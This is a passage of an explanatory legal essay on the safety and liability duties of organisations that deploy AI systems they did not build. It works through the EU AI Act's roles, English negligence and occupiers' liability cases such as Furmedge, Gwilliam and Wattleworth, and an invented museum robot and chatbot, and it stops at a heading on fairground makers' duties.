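# Safety duties of organisations that deploy AI systems they did not build

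## Who a deployer is and where safety duties come from

Many of the museums, shops, airlines and councils that put AI systems in front of the public bought or rented them from somebody else. An organisation that does so is a deployer, and the company that built the system is its developer. The deployer's safety duties to people who encounter the system cover what it must check beforehand, how it must supervise the system, whom it must tell when something goes wrong, and what it must pay when somebody gets hurt.

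The law on deployers' safety duties is new. The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties apply in stages. England has no general statute on liability for AI. Much of the thinking therefore comes from older fields in which one organisation exposes the public to another's machine, especially fairground rides and public events.

### The roles

Article 3 of the AI Act defines a "deployer" as any person, company, public authority or other body "using an AI system under its authority", except for private, non-professional use. A museum that offers a chatbot to its visitors is therefore a deployer, while a family using the same chatbot at home is not. The Act calls the developer a "provider", meaning anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name or trademark.

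An integrator, a firm that builds a product on the developer's model or rents the product out, often sits between the developer and the deployer. The Act has no single term for integrators. It calls one that builds someone else's model into its own system a "downstream provider", and one that merely passes along a finished system a "distributor".

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain "authority", the hard word in the definition, as responsibility for the decision to deploy the system and for how it is actually used. Authority does not require technical control. The guidelines are not binding, since the EU's Court of Justice has the final say, and they cover only one article of the Act, but the definition is the same throughout the Act. On this reading, a museum is still the deployer even if it does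 not understand the robot or pays a contractor to run it on the museum's behalf.

In the Commission's view, a company that commissions an advertisement is not a deployer if it has no say in whether or how the agency uses AI. By the same reasoning, if a museum books an entertainment agency for a children's day and the agency unexpectedly brings a robot, the museum is probably not the robot's deployer. It may still owe a duty of care to people on its premises on other grounds.

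A firm's role is defined separately for each AI system, so one firm can hold several roles. A company that develops a system in-house and then uses it is both provider and deployer. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* that OpenAI is a research lab, supplies models to other firms and deploys its own chatbot.

Chains can also be long. The law firm Clyde & Co lists five kinds of participant in *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026): data providers, developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models that other firms build on), application developers, integrators and deployers. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) lists seven, including brokers and the companies that host the software. Cen and colleagues collected over 13,000 public documents and found relationships among about 9,700 organisations.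 They prefer to call this a network rather than a chain because it contains so many loops and double roles.

The literature does not always use "deployer" as the Act does. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) use "deployer" for the firm in the middle and "user" for the organisation that the Act calls a deployer.

### A museum with a robot and a chatbot

An invented example helps to distinguish the roles. A museum run by a charity hires a humanoid robot from a rental firm for the summer to greet visitors and guide them round the dinosaur hall. The robot maker designed and built the robot. Its speech comes from a language model, which is software that produces text in reply to text. A separate model supplier runs the model on its own servers. The museum also has a chatbot on its website that answers questions about tickets, opening hours and wheelchair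 access. A chatbot company built the chatbot on the same supplier's model and sells it. The museum is in an EU city for questions about the AI Act and in an English city for questions about negligence.

The robot's supply chain has four organisations (model supplier, robot maker, rental firm and museum), or five if one counts whoever sold the model supplier its training data. The robot maker is both the integrator of somebody else's model and the developer of the robot. The museum would likewise be both the provider and the deployer of the chatbot if its own web staff had built it on the supplier's model and put it online under the museum's name.

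| Party | What it can see | What it can change | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | Its own test results and the text that passes through its servers | The model, for all customers at once | The model service, for one customer or for all |
| Robot maker | The design, the fault logs that robots send back, complaints from other sites | Motors, sensors, speed limits, software | Every robot of this type, by remote command |
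| Rental firm | This robot's repair history and earlier customers' complaints | Which robot it sends, repairs, the settings the maker leaves open | The hire |
| Museum | The hall, the crowd, the school bookings, what the robot does minute by minute | Where and when the robot works, barriers, attendants, facts about the collection | This robot, on the spot; the chatbot, by taking it off the website |
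| Chatbot company | Conversations on the museum's site and on other clients' sites | The chatbot's software and filters | The chatbot service |

Only the museum can stop the robot just before it hits somebody. Otherwise it can only move the robot, fence it off or switch it off, and it cannot repair whatever made the arm swing. The model supplier can change the robot's conversation overnight, for reasons unrelated to museums, but has never seen the hall. Visitors can see what the robot does and step back from it, but can do little else.

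### Statute, contract and negligence

In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group backed by the Ministry of Justice, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. Whittaker, who sat on its expert group, writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the statement divides civil liability into responsibilities that people take on voluntarily, mainly by contract, and liability that the law imposes on them, mainly through negligence. Statute and regulation add duties that public authorities enforce.

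A statutory duty exists before anything has gone wrong. Parliament or the EU legislature decides who owes it and what it requires, and a regulator can act on a breach even if nobody was harmed. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, for instance, a deployer of a high-risk system (one in the categories to which the Act attaches its main safety duties) must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. A guide robot may or may not fall into those categories. Either way, an injured visitor seeking compensation will usually have to rely on other law, since the AI Act is mainly for regulators to enforce.

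A contract binds the parties who made it. The rental firm might promise to service the robot every month, and the museum might promise to keep it off the stairs and have an attendant nearby. The firms can also agree who bears a loss and up to what amount. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the Taskforce expects contracts to be the main way in which firms along the chain divide liability. Visitors are usually not party to these contracts. Someone who bought a ticket has a contract with the museum, but a child on a school trip may have none, and no visitor has one with the model supplier.

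That leaves negligence, the branch of English law that makes people pay for harm they cause by carelessness, whether or not they promised anything. A claimant must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused damage. Suppose the robot turns to point at a skeleton and its arm strikes an eight-year-old.

The claimant must first show that the defendant owed this child reasonable care. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that an AI system has no legal personality, so nobody can sue it or be liable for its wrongs in the way an employer is liable for an employee's. The claim must therefore be against a person or firm for its own conduct. The museum is the obvious candidate because it let the child in and put the robot there, although the rules are more complicated when the equipment belongs to someone else.

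A duty is harder to establish further up the chain. According to A&O Shearman's account of the statement, the developer of a narrowly targeted application may owe a duty if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, hard to spot and harmful. The developer of a general-purpose model probably owes no duty for uses that it could not foresee or that others had not tested enough.

A defendant breaches its duty of care when it takes less care than a person of ordinary prudence would take in its position. The test is objective and does not require perfection. A court will ask whether a reasonable museum would have let a robot with moving arms work within reach of a school party with no attendant beside it, not whether the museum's staff did their best. For AI, the Taskforce expects courts to look at industry guidance, expert evidence, and how the defendant chose and tested the model.

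Causation usually depends on a "but for" test: the museum caused the injury only if the child would have escaped it had the museum taken proper care. If the arm moved too fast for any attendant to react, failing to post one was careless but did not cause the injury. The museum might still be liable for something else, such as letting children stand that close. The claim also requires damage, meaning real harm. If the arm narrowly misses the child, there is no claim for injury, however careless the museum was, which is one reason regulators want duties that apply before an accident happens.

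The harm must also have been foreseeable, and lawyers disagree about how foreseeable AI errors are. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who argues that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless the system is explainable or transparent. If so, a deployer could often argue that nobody could have predicted the error. The Taskforce takes a much stricter view, quoted by Pinsent Masons, that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for what an AI does autonomously "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable".

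Whether a harm was foreseeable depends on how broadly its "kind" is defined. Nobody could have predicted exactly when and how the robot would swing its arm, but it is easy to predict that a robot with arms might hit someone in a crowd, or that a chatbot might give a visitor the wrong information about step-free access. For the sorts of harm that a museum visitor is likely to suffer, the Taskforce's view seems the better guide. That view is still a prediction, because the Taskforce's statement does not bind the courts and very few AI liability cases have reached them.

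### Why the public is different from an office

When an employee drafts letters with an AI tool, her employer has chosen the tool and can train her to use it. She can read each letter before it goes out, so she has a chance to catch mistakes before they reach anyone else.

In the dinosaur hall there is often no such person in between. Reed and colleagues call whoever is at the end of the chain the "recipient", someone who experiences the AI's action but had no part in producing it. Museum visitors are recipients in a strong sense, because they came for the dinosaurs and did not choose the robot. They cannot inspect it, and its maker has promised them nothing. Many of them are children, who may run at it, hang on its arm or believe whatever it tells them.

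English courts can reduce damages when the injured person was partly at fault, which is called contributory negligence. The Taskforce thinks this is more likely to matter in commercial settings, for example where a user ignored the instructions or warnings that came with a system. Museum visitors never received the robot's instructions. An office can rely partly on trained users for safety, but a museum has to rely almost entirely on the site, the robot and the staff.

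A public place also has no fixed membership. The AI Act's term "publicly accessible space", which matters mostly for its rules on biometric identification, covers any physical place open to an undetermined number of people, whatever the conditions of entry, so it includes a museum that sells tickets. A&O Shearman, discussing the developers of general-purpose systems, note that English courts are very reluctant to find a duty towards an indeterminate class of people. The museum's visitors are clearly such a class to a model supplier, but the museum can know from a booking that sixty children aged nine will arrive at ten o'clock.

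### What the deployer knows and what the developer knows

The central difficulty for all of these duties is that the knowledge needed to keep people safe is split between organisations. The robot maker and the model supplier know how their own products work, which the museum does not, but only the museum knows the hall and the public. Recital 93 of the AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, explains that deployers have duties because they are best placed to see how a system will be used and who will be affected, including vulnerable groups. Reed and colleagues write that developers know the limitations and failure modes of their models, that organisations further down the chain may not know them, and that no single actor has the complete picture.

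*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each firm can plausibly blame another in the chain and poor records make it hard to find the point of failure. Reed and colleagues would keep primary responsibility with the organisation that uses the AI and give the others a share based on what they contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. They have regulated firms such as banks in mind, but the argument also applies fairly well to museums, perhaps with more force, since a bank has a compliance department and a museum may have only one person who looks after health and safety.

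How far the gap can be closed depends on its cause. Reed and colleagues give three reasons for it. The first is that suppliers know of a risk but don't disclose it, most likely for commercial confidentiality. Disclosure rules can help with that. Developers must make high-risk systems understandable to deployers, which Recital 72 presents as an answer to the opacity of AI. The Act goes further when another firm takes over the provider's role for a system. Under Article 25, as amended in July 2026, the original provider must then normally tell its successor about "known limitations and failure modes". A museum that uses the robot as it arrived is not a successor, so it has to rely on the instructions for use, in which the developer states what the system is for and how to use it properly.

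Sometimes the supplier cannot disclose a risk because it does not know of it either. The last reason, and the most awkward for a deployer, is that a risk can arise from the way several firms' products work together. Suppose the model supplier releases an update in June that makes the model's answers livelier. The robot maker's software matches gestures to speech, so the museum's robot now points more often and more widely. The robot stands at the top of a ramp in the dinosaur hall, where its hand is level with the heads of the children coming up. Both companies tested their own part and found nothing wrong. The museum also found nothing wrong when it tried the robot on the ramp in May, before the update.

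## Duty of care: when an organiser answers for equipment someone else built

If the livelier robot hits a child on the ramp, the museum will first argue that it built neither the robot nor the model, and that someone else made the mistake. English judges take that defence seriously, but its success depends on the museum's relationship with the child and with its suppliers, and on what the museum checked before opening.

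### Failing to prevent someone else's negligence

In June 2004 a horse broke free at the Appleby Horse Fair in Cumbria and kicked Mr Glaister in the head as he tried to catch its lead. Nobody identified the owner, so Mr Glaister sued the town council, arguing that it should have arranged public liability insurance, which pays members of the public when an event injures them. He won at trial, but the Court of Appeal reversed the decision in *Glaister v Appleby-in-Westmorland Town Council* (2009).

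In *Furmedge & Ors v Chester-Le-Street District Council* (2011), the High Court quoted at length Lord Justice Toulson's statement of the general rule. If a third person negligently injures somebody, a defendant is not ordinarily liable merely because it could have foreseen and prevented the injury. Toulson reasoned that this branch of law rests on blame, and that a wider rule would turn it into a way of shifting losses on to anyone who might have stopped them.

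He called the rule a starting point and described two kinds of relationship that create exceptions. The first is between the defendant and the injured person. Employers must look after their employees, and occupiers must look after their visitors, which includes keeping them reasonably safe from activities that the occupier allows others to carry on there. The second is between the defendant and whoever did the harm. An employer answers for its employees, for example, and in an older case the Home Office could be liable for harm done by young offenders whom prison officers had taken on an outing and allegedly failed to supervise.

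The town council had no such relationship with Mr Glaister or with the horse's owner. It did not occupy the land where the accident happened, and it sat on a committee with no power to direct the fair. Peter Wake, a lawyer at Weightmans, notes that the council had encouraged people to come and that up to 45,000 a day did. The court refused to base liability on that encouragement, partly because Toulson feared that volunteers would stop supporting such events. By the same reasoning, a council that advertises a robotics weekend run on other people's land with other people's robots would probably not be liable to a visitor injured by one of the robots.

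### Dreamspace V

The organisers in *Furmedge* had done much more than advertise. Dreamspace V was an inflatable artwork by Maurice Agis, about fifty metres square and five metres high, made of coloured PVC cells that visitors walked through. On 23 July 2006 it stood in Riverside Park in Chester-le-Street, County Durham. A gust got under its rear edge, the anchor points gave way one after another, and the structure took off with people inside. By one estimate it travelled 85 metres before trees and a security camera pole stopped it. Claire Furmedge and Elizabeth Collings died, and several other people suffered serious injuries.

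The wind was not exceptionally strong. An inspector from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, found that Agis had planned for 40 ground anchors. Calculations based on the design standards showed that the structure needed at least 80 of the type he used. The ropes had less than half the strength expected for their size, and knots weakened them further. When the wind turned, two anchors took most of the load on a quarter of the structure, which should have had at least 20 anchors. Agis had no engineering qualifications and had never hired an engineer to check the anchorage.

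Agis was uninsured, and he died before the case reached the High Court, leaving no money in his estate. By then the bereaved families and most of the injured had received settlements, and the insurers of two organisations were disputing who should pay. One organisation was the district council, which owned the ground and had approached Agis about exhibiting there. The other was Brouhaha International, a small arts charity whose executive director was Agis's son Giles and whose staff had helped put up the structure.

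The council's arts staff rightly asked for a risk assessment in March 2006 and again in May. On 1 June Giles Agis faxed them a single page that his father had written for an earlier version of Dreamspace, though Dreamspace V was a new structure on its first public tour. The page listed 40 stakes, evacuation and a team of stewards as precautions against high winds and torrential rain, with a note at the foot that it was difficult to be precise about the maximum wind speed.

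The council's arts officer thought the assessment was not very comprehensive, and the park's operations manager thought it very basic, but no engineer ever heard their doubts. Both assumed that the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of council officers and emergency services, would catch any gaps. Nobody had properly explained to them that the panel only gave advice and that the department promoting the event was responsible for the final decision. The health and safety officer who usually attended missed the panel's meeting, only the chairman had the papers, and only the fire officer raised any queries.

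There had also been warnings. Earlier that summer, Dreamspace V had stood outside Liverpool's Metropolitan Cathedral, stewarded by Brouhaha's staff and held down by water-filled tanks instead of stakes. The staff saw it lift off the ground, by about 70 centimetres according to one of them, and their manager closed it when the wind picked up, sometimes for whole days. Nobody told the council, and Giles Agis accepted in court that in the council's place he would have wanted to know. Hours before the accident, the floor lifted again. Maurice Agis had more ropes and pegs put in and let people back inside.

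### Who is an occupier, and who pays what share

Brouhaha relied on *Glaister* to argue that the negligence was Maurice Agis's and that its own staff had merely worked under his direction. Mr Justice Foskett replied that the case was not about failing to prevent a third party's breach. If Brouhaha was an occupier of the structure, or had taken on enough responsibility for what happened in it, it had its own duty to see that the people inside were reasonably safe, even if others had the same duty.

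For this purpose, an occupier is anyone with enough control over premises to ensure their safety and to appreciate that carelessness may injure the people who come in. Control can be partial and shared, so one place can have several occupiers. Brouhaha's staff had glued the cells together, put the structure up and taken it down in Liverpool, then put it up again and stewarded it in Chester-le-Street. All of this work together made Brouhaha an occupier, though stewarding alone would not have been enough. The conclusion was stronger because Brouhaha should have appreciated the danger from what its staff had seen in Liverpool. Foskett would also have found a duty in ordinary negligence.

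He was less sure about the council. It owned the ground but had no physical control over the artwork or who went into it, so he was inclined to think it was not an occupier of the structure. He did not have to decide, because the council accepted liability for not carrying out its own risk assessment. It had also pleaded guilty to a criminal offence, on the basis that it had failed to scrutinise Agis's assessment adequately, and had paid a £20,000 fine. Because the council conceded the point and no judge ruled on it, *Furmedge* is weaker authority than it may look for the proposition that a mere host must check another party's equipment.

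Foskett then had to decide the apportionment, which is how a court divides one sum of damages among several parties at fault. He started from an equal split, since both organisations had failed to question the same inadequate page, with the same result. He then increased Brouhaha's share because it had seen the structure lift in Liverpool and had told nobody at the council. The council wanted Brouhaha to bear two thirds. Foskett thought that was too much, given how serious the council's own failure was, and set the shares at 45% for the council and 55% for Brouhaha.

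The judge admitted that there was probably no "right" answer. He also wrote that Maurice Agis would almost certainly have borne the largest share if he had been an effective party. The 45% is therefore the council's share of damages that only two parties could pay, and it overstates the council's part in causing the accident. Brouhaha's size and charitable status had "very limited significance", though a small museum might hope to rely on the same factors.

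### What counts as a proper check

An organiser that has checked its contractor properly has a defence. Under the Occupiers' Liability Act 1957, an occupier owes every visitor a "common duty of care", which is a duty to take reasonable care that the visitor is reasonably safe in using the premises for the purpose of the visit. Section 2(4)(b) covers dangers caused by an independent contractor's faulty "construction, maintenance or repair". Without further grounds for liability, the occupier is not liable for such a danger if it acted reasonably in giving the work to a contractor and took whatever steps were reasonable to check that the contractor was competent and had done the work properly.

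Two cases from before the Act show how much the required check depends on the job. In *Haseldine v Daw* (1941), engineers carelessly repaired a lift in a block of flats, and it fell down its shaft and injured a visitor. The landlord was not liable, because he had hired a competent firm and could not judge its work himself, but the engineers were. In *Woodward v Mayor of Hastings* (1945), a pupil slipped on a school step that a cleaner had brushed clear of snow and left icy. The school's governors were liable, because it takes no technical knowledge to see that a step is icy.

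Fairground equipment falls somewhere in between. A hospital hired a "splat-wall", which visitors jump at from a small trampoline, for a fundraising fair. Its fundraising manager had found the hire firm in the telephone book. The firm assembled the wall incorrectly, and a visitor was hurt when her foot caught in the padding's cover. The hospital had paid an extra £100 for the firm's staff to run the equipment and for the firm's insurance to cover the event, but that insurance had expired four days before the fair. The visitor settled with the firm for £5,000 and sued the hospital for the rest of what she would have recovered from an insured firm.

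In the Court of Appeal case *Gwilliam v West Hertfordshire Hospitals NHS Trust and Others* (2002), the Lord Chief Justice held that the hospital undoubtedly owed the claimant a duty. Running a splat-wall is not construction, maintenance or repair, so section 2(4)(b) applied only by analogy, as one example of how an occupier can discharge its duty. The hospital had done enough by going to a firm in the business, having that firm's staff operate the equipment, and arranging to have the benefit of the firm's insurance. Checking the dates on the policy would have shown that it did not cover the event, but the court did not require the hospital to do so.

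A cricket club that had checked less lost its case a year later. It let two men put on a pyrotechnic display at its fundraising fair without written safety plans or public liability insurance. The Litigation Letter's *Cricket club liable for firework injury* says they were not paid. The men brought in an untrained helper, and a tube exploded in his face as he filled it with gunpowder. The Estates Gazette's *Bottomley v Todmorden Cricket Club and others* reports that the trial judge found the team amateurish in a field that demands the highest professionalism, whatever impression it may have given the club. The Court of Appeal agreed in 2003 that the club had not taken reasonable care in choosing its contractor.

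Reports of *Bottomley* differ on how much the missing insurance mattered. The Law Gazette's *Landowner promoting pyrotechnic display on its land* describes an obligation to ensure that the display team had cover. The swarb.co.uk summary *Bottomley v Todmorden Cricket Club* treats insurance as relevant to whether the club had chosen a competent contractor. This second, narrower reading fits better with a 2004 Court of Appeal case about a nightclub whose door contractor had no public liability insurance. A doorman had seriously injured a man while throwing him out, and according to the Solicitors Journal's *Bouncing liability*, a county court had held the club liable for not ensuring that the contractor was insured. The Court of Appeal disagreed. As *Naylor (T/A Mainstreet) v Payling* summarises the ruling, the club's duty was to assess the contractor's competence. The doormen held local authority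 licences, and the club did not need to enquire further except in unusual circumstances.

*Glaister* weakened the insurance duty further, because the claim there was for the money that a missing policy would have paid. A note in Estates Gazette concludes that the decision casts doubt on *Gwilliam*. An English organiser therefore probably has no separate duty to make sure that its contractor is insured. It is still wise to ask, because an uninsured contractor may be careless in other ways too.

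The most thorough checks in these cases were at the Goodwood motor circuit in Sussex. Simon Wattleworth died there in November 1998 when his Austin Healey left the track and hit an earth bank faced with lorry tyres. Goodwood's managers, who were not experts in track safety, had consulted the Motor Sports Association, which licensed circuits. Its inspector had visited repeatedly, knew that amateurs drove there as well as racers, and had approved the bank. When regular users of the circuit wrote to complain that tyres full of earth would hook cars instead of deflecting them, Goodwood passed their letters to the inspector.

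In *Wattleworth v Goodwood Road Racing Company Ltd & Ors* (2004), Mr Justice Davis held in the High Court that Goodwood had discharged its duty by fully instructing the acknowledged experts and following their recommendations exactly. The widow's lawyers argued that Goodwood should be liable for any negligent design and could then recover the money from the experts. Davis rejected this, holding that the 1957 Act requires reasonable care and had superseded the older rule that made a circuit's occupier liable for its contractors' carelessness. But he said his conclusion would "doubtless" have been different if the association had limited its advice to licensed races and Goodwood had not sought other advice for amateur days.

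Neither Goodwood nor the council in Chester-le-Street could have calculated the forces itself. Goodwood told its expert everything, including the unfavourable facts, while the council passed a one-page document from one office to another.

### When a good contractor is not enough

Some duties are non-delegable: their holder stays liable even after hiring a competent contractor to perform them. The leading modern case is *Woodland v Swimming Teachers Association* (2013), in which a schoolgirl suffered a serious brain injury during a swimming lesson that her education authority had arranged through outside contractors. The Supreme Court held that the authority could owe her such a duty because she was a child in the school's charge, she had no control over how it looked after her, and the school had handed over part of the job it had undertaken to do.

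Most museum visitors are not in the museum's charge in this sense, because they come and go as they like and children usually have a parent or teacher with them. Children whose parents leave them at a museum holiday club for the day are much closer to being in its charge. If the museum let the rental firm's robot run part of the club's programme, a court might well hold the museum liable for the firm's negligence, even if the museum had chosen the firm carefully.

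Judges have also held those who commission exceptionally dangerous work liable for their contractors. The old authority is *Honeywill and Stein v Larkin Brothers* (1934), in which a photographer set fire to a cinema with flash powder. According to the swarb.co.uk summary, the court in *Bottomley* thought the 1957 Act had not weakened it. In 2008, though, the Court of Appeal confined the principle to activities that are exceptionally dangerous whatever precautions people take, so it would not cover a slow robot behind a barrier.

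Vicarious liability, by contrast, makes one party, usually an employer, liable for another's wrong even when it was not at fault itself. In *Stephanus Bernardus Burger v Risk Solutions BG Limited & Anor* (2026), two door supervisors restrained a man outside a Wetherspoon pub so forcefully that they dislocated his hip. They worked for a security firm that was contractually responsible for directing and controlling them. The man won £69,775.50 from the pub company at trial, but the Court of Appeal overturned the award. CMS's *Vicarious liability and independent contractors* explains that the security firm had been dissolved without effective insurance, so his judgment against it was worthless.

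The Court of Appeal drew a contrast with an earlier case, *Hawley v Luminar Leisure* (2006), in which a nightclub was vicariously liable for a doorman whom another firm employed. The club's manager had told the doormen where to stand and when to move, and they wore the club's uniform. So if the museum's own staff give detailed orders to an attendant from the rental firm, the museum may become liable for the attendant's mistakes. Taking close charge of the robot's safety may therefore extend the museum's liability, but the museum should do it anyway. Giving the attendant no detailed orders might avoid vicarious liability, but the museum would still owe its own duty to its visitors and would find it harder to show that it had met that duty.

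### The American rule

American law reaches a similar position more directly. Under section 415 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, anyone who possesses land and holds it open to the public must use reasonable care to protect visitors from unreasonably dangerous activities or conditions for which a contractor or concessionaire on the land is responsible. A concessionaire is a business that runs its own stall or ride on someone else's land. The *Restatement* is a summary of case law by the American Law Institute that courts often follow but are not bound by.

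The rule grew out of fairground cases. At the start of the twentieth century, in *Thornton v Maine State Agricultural Society*, Maine's highest court considered a case in which someone was struck by a bullet from a shooting gallery that a fair society had allowed on its grounds. The fact that someone else ran the gallery did not by itself relieve the society of responsibility, because the society had let the public in and could decide which attractions to allow and on what terms.

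Section 415 expressly covers concessionaires, so an American court need not consider, as the English court did in *Gwilliam*, whether running an attraction resembles construction or repair. The standard is still reasonable care, so an American museum that chose and checked its robot supplier sensibly would have much the same defence as an English one.

### Why a deployer should owe the duty

These decisions are about ropes, tyres, fireworks and doormen, and they apply to AI only by analogy. A deployer could dispute the analogy at several points, so it helps to examine the argument one premise at a time.

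The argument that the museum owes a duty of care starts with its invitation to the public. It opens its hall to visitors and puts the robot there for them to meet, as the hospital did with the splat-wall. *Glaister* shows that encouraging people to attend is not enough, so the argument must also show that the museum has control.

The museum decides whether the robot operates, where it stands and who may come near it. An organiser keeps this kind of control even when it contracts with a specialist. In November 2015 a lorry delivering a dodgems ride ran over Joanne Jagger as she wheeled her bicycle across Midsummer Common in Cambridge, where a charity was preparing a fireworks event with a fair. She lost a leg. According to the High Court's *Jagger v Holland & Ors* (2020), the charity and the showman running the fair each believed that the other was responsible for getting the lorries safely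 across the Common. Their contract left "control, possession and management" of the Common with the charity. The charity admitted liability to Ms Jagger shortly before the hearing, and the judge held that it bore overall responsibility for the event.

The museum controls whether visitors are exposed to an AI system, even if the supplier can change the system's behaviour overnight. The duty is about exposure, so it applies even when the deployer can't control that behaviour. Likewise, the council in Chester-le-Street could not control the wind but could have kept people out of the structure.

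The next factor is the visitor's inability to check the equipment. The woman at the hospital fair had no instruction in using the splat-wall and did not know that the firm had assembled it wrongly. Davis wrote in *Wattleworth* that drivers at Goodwood were entitled to assume that whoever had taken responsibility for safety had used all due care. Those drivers could at least look at the tyres, whereas a nine-year-old on a ramp cannot see the setting that controls how widely a robot gestures.

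The last premise is that asking for proof costs little. The council could have emailed Agis, at almost no cost, to ask who had calculated the anchorage and for which structure. Checking the answer might have been expensive, because the council had nobody who could assess such a structure and would have needed outside consultants. But an organiser that cannot afford the consultant, and whose supplier has no calculation to show, can always cancel, which for the council would have meant losing an attraction for two weekends.

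Together these premises support a duty to ask for evidence of safety, to read it, and to act on what it contains or leaves out, but not a duty to guarantee that nothing will go wrong. Toulson's worry about discouraging public events still deserves some weight, and section 1 of the Compensation Act 2006 allows courts to consider whether liability would deter desirable activities. Karen Grant and Caplan, of the law firm Kennedys, note that Brouhaha apparently never raised that Act, although Parliament had such organisations in mind. The Act might have helped Brouhaha a little, but it is hard to believe that it would have excused anyone for accepting a risk assessment written for a different structure.

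### Can a non-expert judge an expert's work?

Museums rarely employ roboticists, and a duty to judge equipment they cannot understand looks very much like liability without fault. The landlord in *Haseldine* did not understand lifts, but he escaped liability because he had hired people who did. His ignorance would not have excused him if he had failed to get that help.

A layperson could have seen much of what went wrong at Chester-le-Street. Council staff needed to notice that no engineer had worked out how many anchors the structure required, but they did not need to know that the number was 80. A person with no technical training can ask which version of the equipment a document covers, who set its limits and with what qualifications, under what conditions the equipment must stop, and whether it has caused trouble elsewhere. Those questions would have shown that the faxed page was inadequate,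 and the last might have revealed what had happened in Liverpool. Grant and Caplan observe that the 1957 Act does not require a written risk assessment, but that courts increasingly look for one.

Relying on experts works less well for AI than for racetracks. Goodwood could consult a body that everyone in the sport recognised as the authority. A museum may find one specialist to vouch for the robot's motors and another for its electrical safety, but nobody of similar standing to vouch for how the language model and the arm behave together in a crowd. A reasonable museum would then reduce visitors' exposure by fencing off the robot or keeping its arms still, or do without the robot. If it goes ahead without these precautions, it can hardly claim to have relied on experts.

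### The museum's robot

The museum almost certainly owes the child a duty of care because it occupies the dinosaur hall and invited the child in. It would owe the same duty over the entertainment agency's unexpected robot, even though it is probably not that robot's deployer. If a member of staff sees the robot come in and lets it stay, the museum has chosen to allow it.

It is harder to say whether the museum has done enough. Hiring a robot, like running a splat-wall, is not construction or repair, so section 2(4)(b) would again apply by analogy. Choosing to hire a robot instead of building one is clearly reasonable. The museum should be able to show that it checked the rental firm's competence by looking into its record, including any trouble at earlier sites. To check that the work was properly done, it should have a safety assessment that covers this model of robot, with its present software,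 in a crowded public hall with a ramp and children.

The June update weakens the museum's position. The museum's trial on the ramp in May tested software that the robot no longer runs, much as Agis's risk assessment described a structure that visitors to Chester-le-Street never entered. If the museum received notice of the update and nobody there asked what it changed, a court could easily find a breach. If it received no notice, it would have a better case, provided that it had asked in advance to hear about changes. A court might also expect the attendants to have noticed for themselves that the arms were swinging wider, which is closer to seeing ice on a step than to judging a lift repair. How closely staff must watch children around equipment, the issue in the bouncy-castle case *Perry v Harris* (2008), is a question of supervision.

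The rental firm could end up in Brouhaha's position. Suppose the same robot had knocked a visitor's glasses off at a shopping centre in April and the firm had not told the museum. The firm would then have had a warning that the museum lacked, as Brouhaha had after Liverpool, and a court dividing the damages would probably count this against the firm. If the firm had also set the robot up in the hall and supplied its operators, it might well owe the visitors a duty of its own. Advice can also create a duty. The Motor Sports Association owed one to Wattleworth because its inspector knew that Goodwood would follow his recommendations on every kind of driving day, although the judge found that he had taken reasonable care. A technician from the rental firm who tells the museum that the ramp is a good spot is in a similar position.

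### The museum's chatbot

The 1957 Act concerns premises, so it would be of little help to a visitor who used the museum's chatbot at home, days before coming. She would have to rely on ordinary negligence, or on contract if she bought a ticket. Her claim would then depend largely on what kind of loss she suffered.

Suppose the chatbot tells a wheelchair user that she can enter by the goods ramp, and she tips over because it is far too steep. English courts find a duty of care fairly readily when the injury is physical. The judgment in *Wattleworth* quotes Lord Justice Hobhouse's reasoning in *Perrett v Collins* (1998), a case about an inspector who had certified an unsafe home-built aircraft. He reasoned that a defendant with some control over a situation that will injure people if it is dangerous must take reasonable care, and that it makes no legal difference whether the carelessness is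 in words or actions. The museum controls both the ramp and the website, and it could easily have checked what the chatbot told people about access.

Suppose the chatbot wrongly tells her there is a lift to the upper galleries, and she spends £90 on a train to see an exhibition she cannot reach. She has suffered pure economic loss, meaning lost money without injury or damage to property. Courts are much more cautious about such claims. Since *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), a claimant who has lost money through a careless statement has generally had to show that the defendant took on responsibility for its accuracy and that she reasonably relied on it. She would have a fairly good claim against a museum that answers questions about its own building on its own website, since nobody is better placed to know whether it has a lift. The claim would be far weaker if she had asked the same chatbot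 which hotel to book.

In a closely related case, *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a passenger relied on the airline's website chatbot, which wrongly told him that he could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which hears small claims, held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. The decision does not bind English courts or other Canadian ones, but its reasoning would easily apply to a museum.

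The museum might try to protect itself with a warning under the chat window that answers may contain mistakes. Davis accepted in *Wattleworth* that an adviser can limit its responsibility with an explicit disclaimer, but he found the general wording on the association's licence too weak to cancel the specific advice its inspector had given. A vague warning beneath a confident, specific answer about lifts could fail in the same way. Having the chatbot quote the access page word for word would be safer and not much harder.

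## Divided responsibility: how fairground ride safety assigns tasks to maker, operator and inspector

In the cases about Dreamspace V, the splat-wall and the racetrack, judges decided after an accident what the organiser should have checked. Fairground regulation settles much of this before a ride opens, by giving separate tasks to the maker, the operator (the ride's owner or manager) and an inspector.

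ASTM International, which publishes voluntary technical standards, sets out makers' duties in one standard, F1193, and operators' duties in another, F770. According to IAAPA, the attractions industry's trade association, the committee responsible for them includes park operators, makers, officials and consumer advocates. The standards become binding where a law adopts them. The Regulatory Review reported in 2022 that about 35 American states refer to ASTM standards in their ride rules.

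### What the maker does

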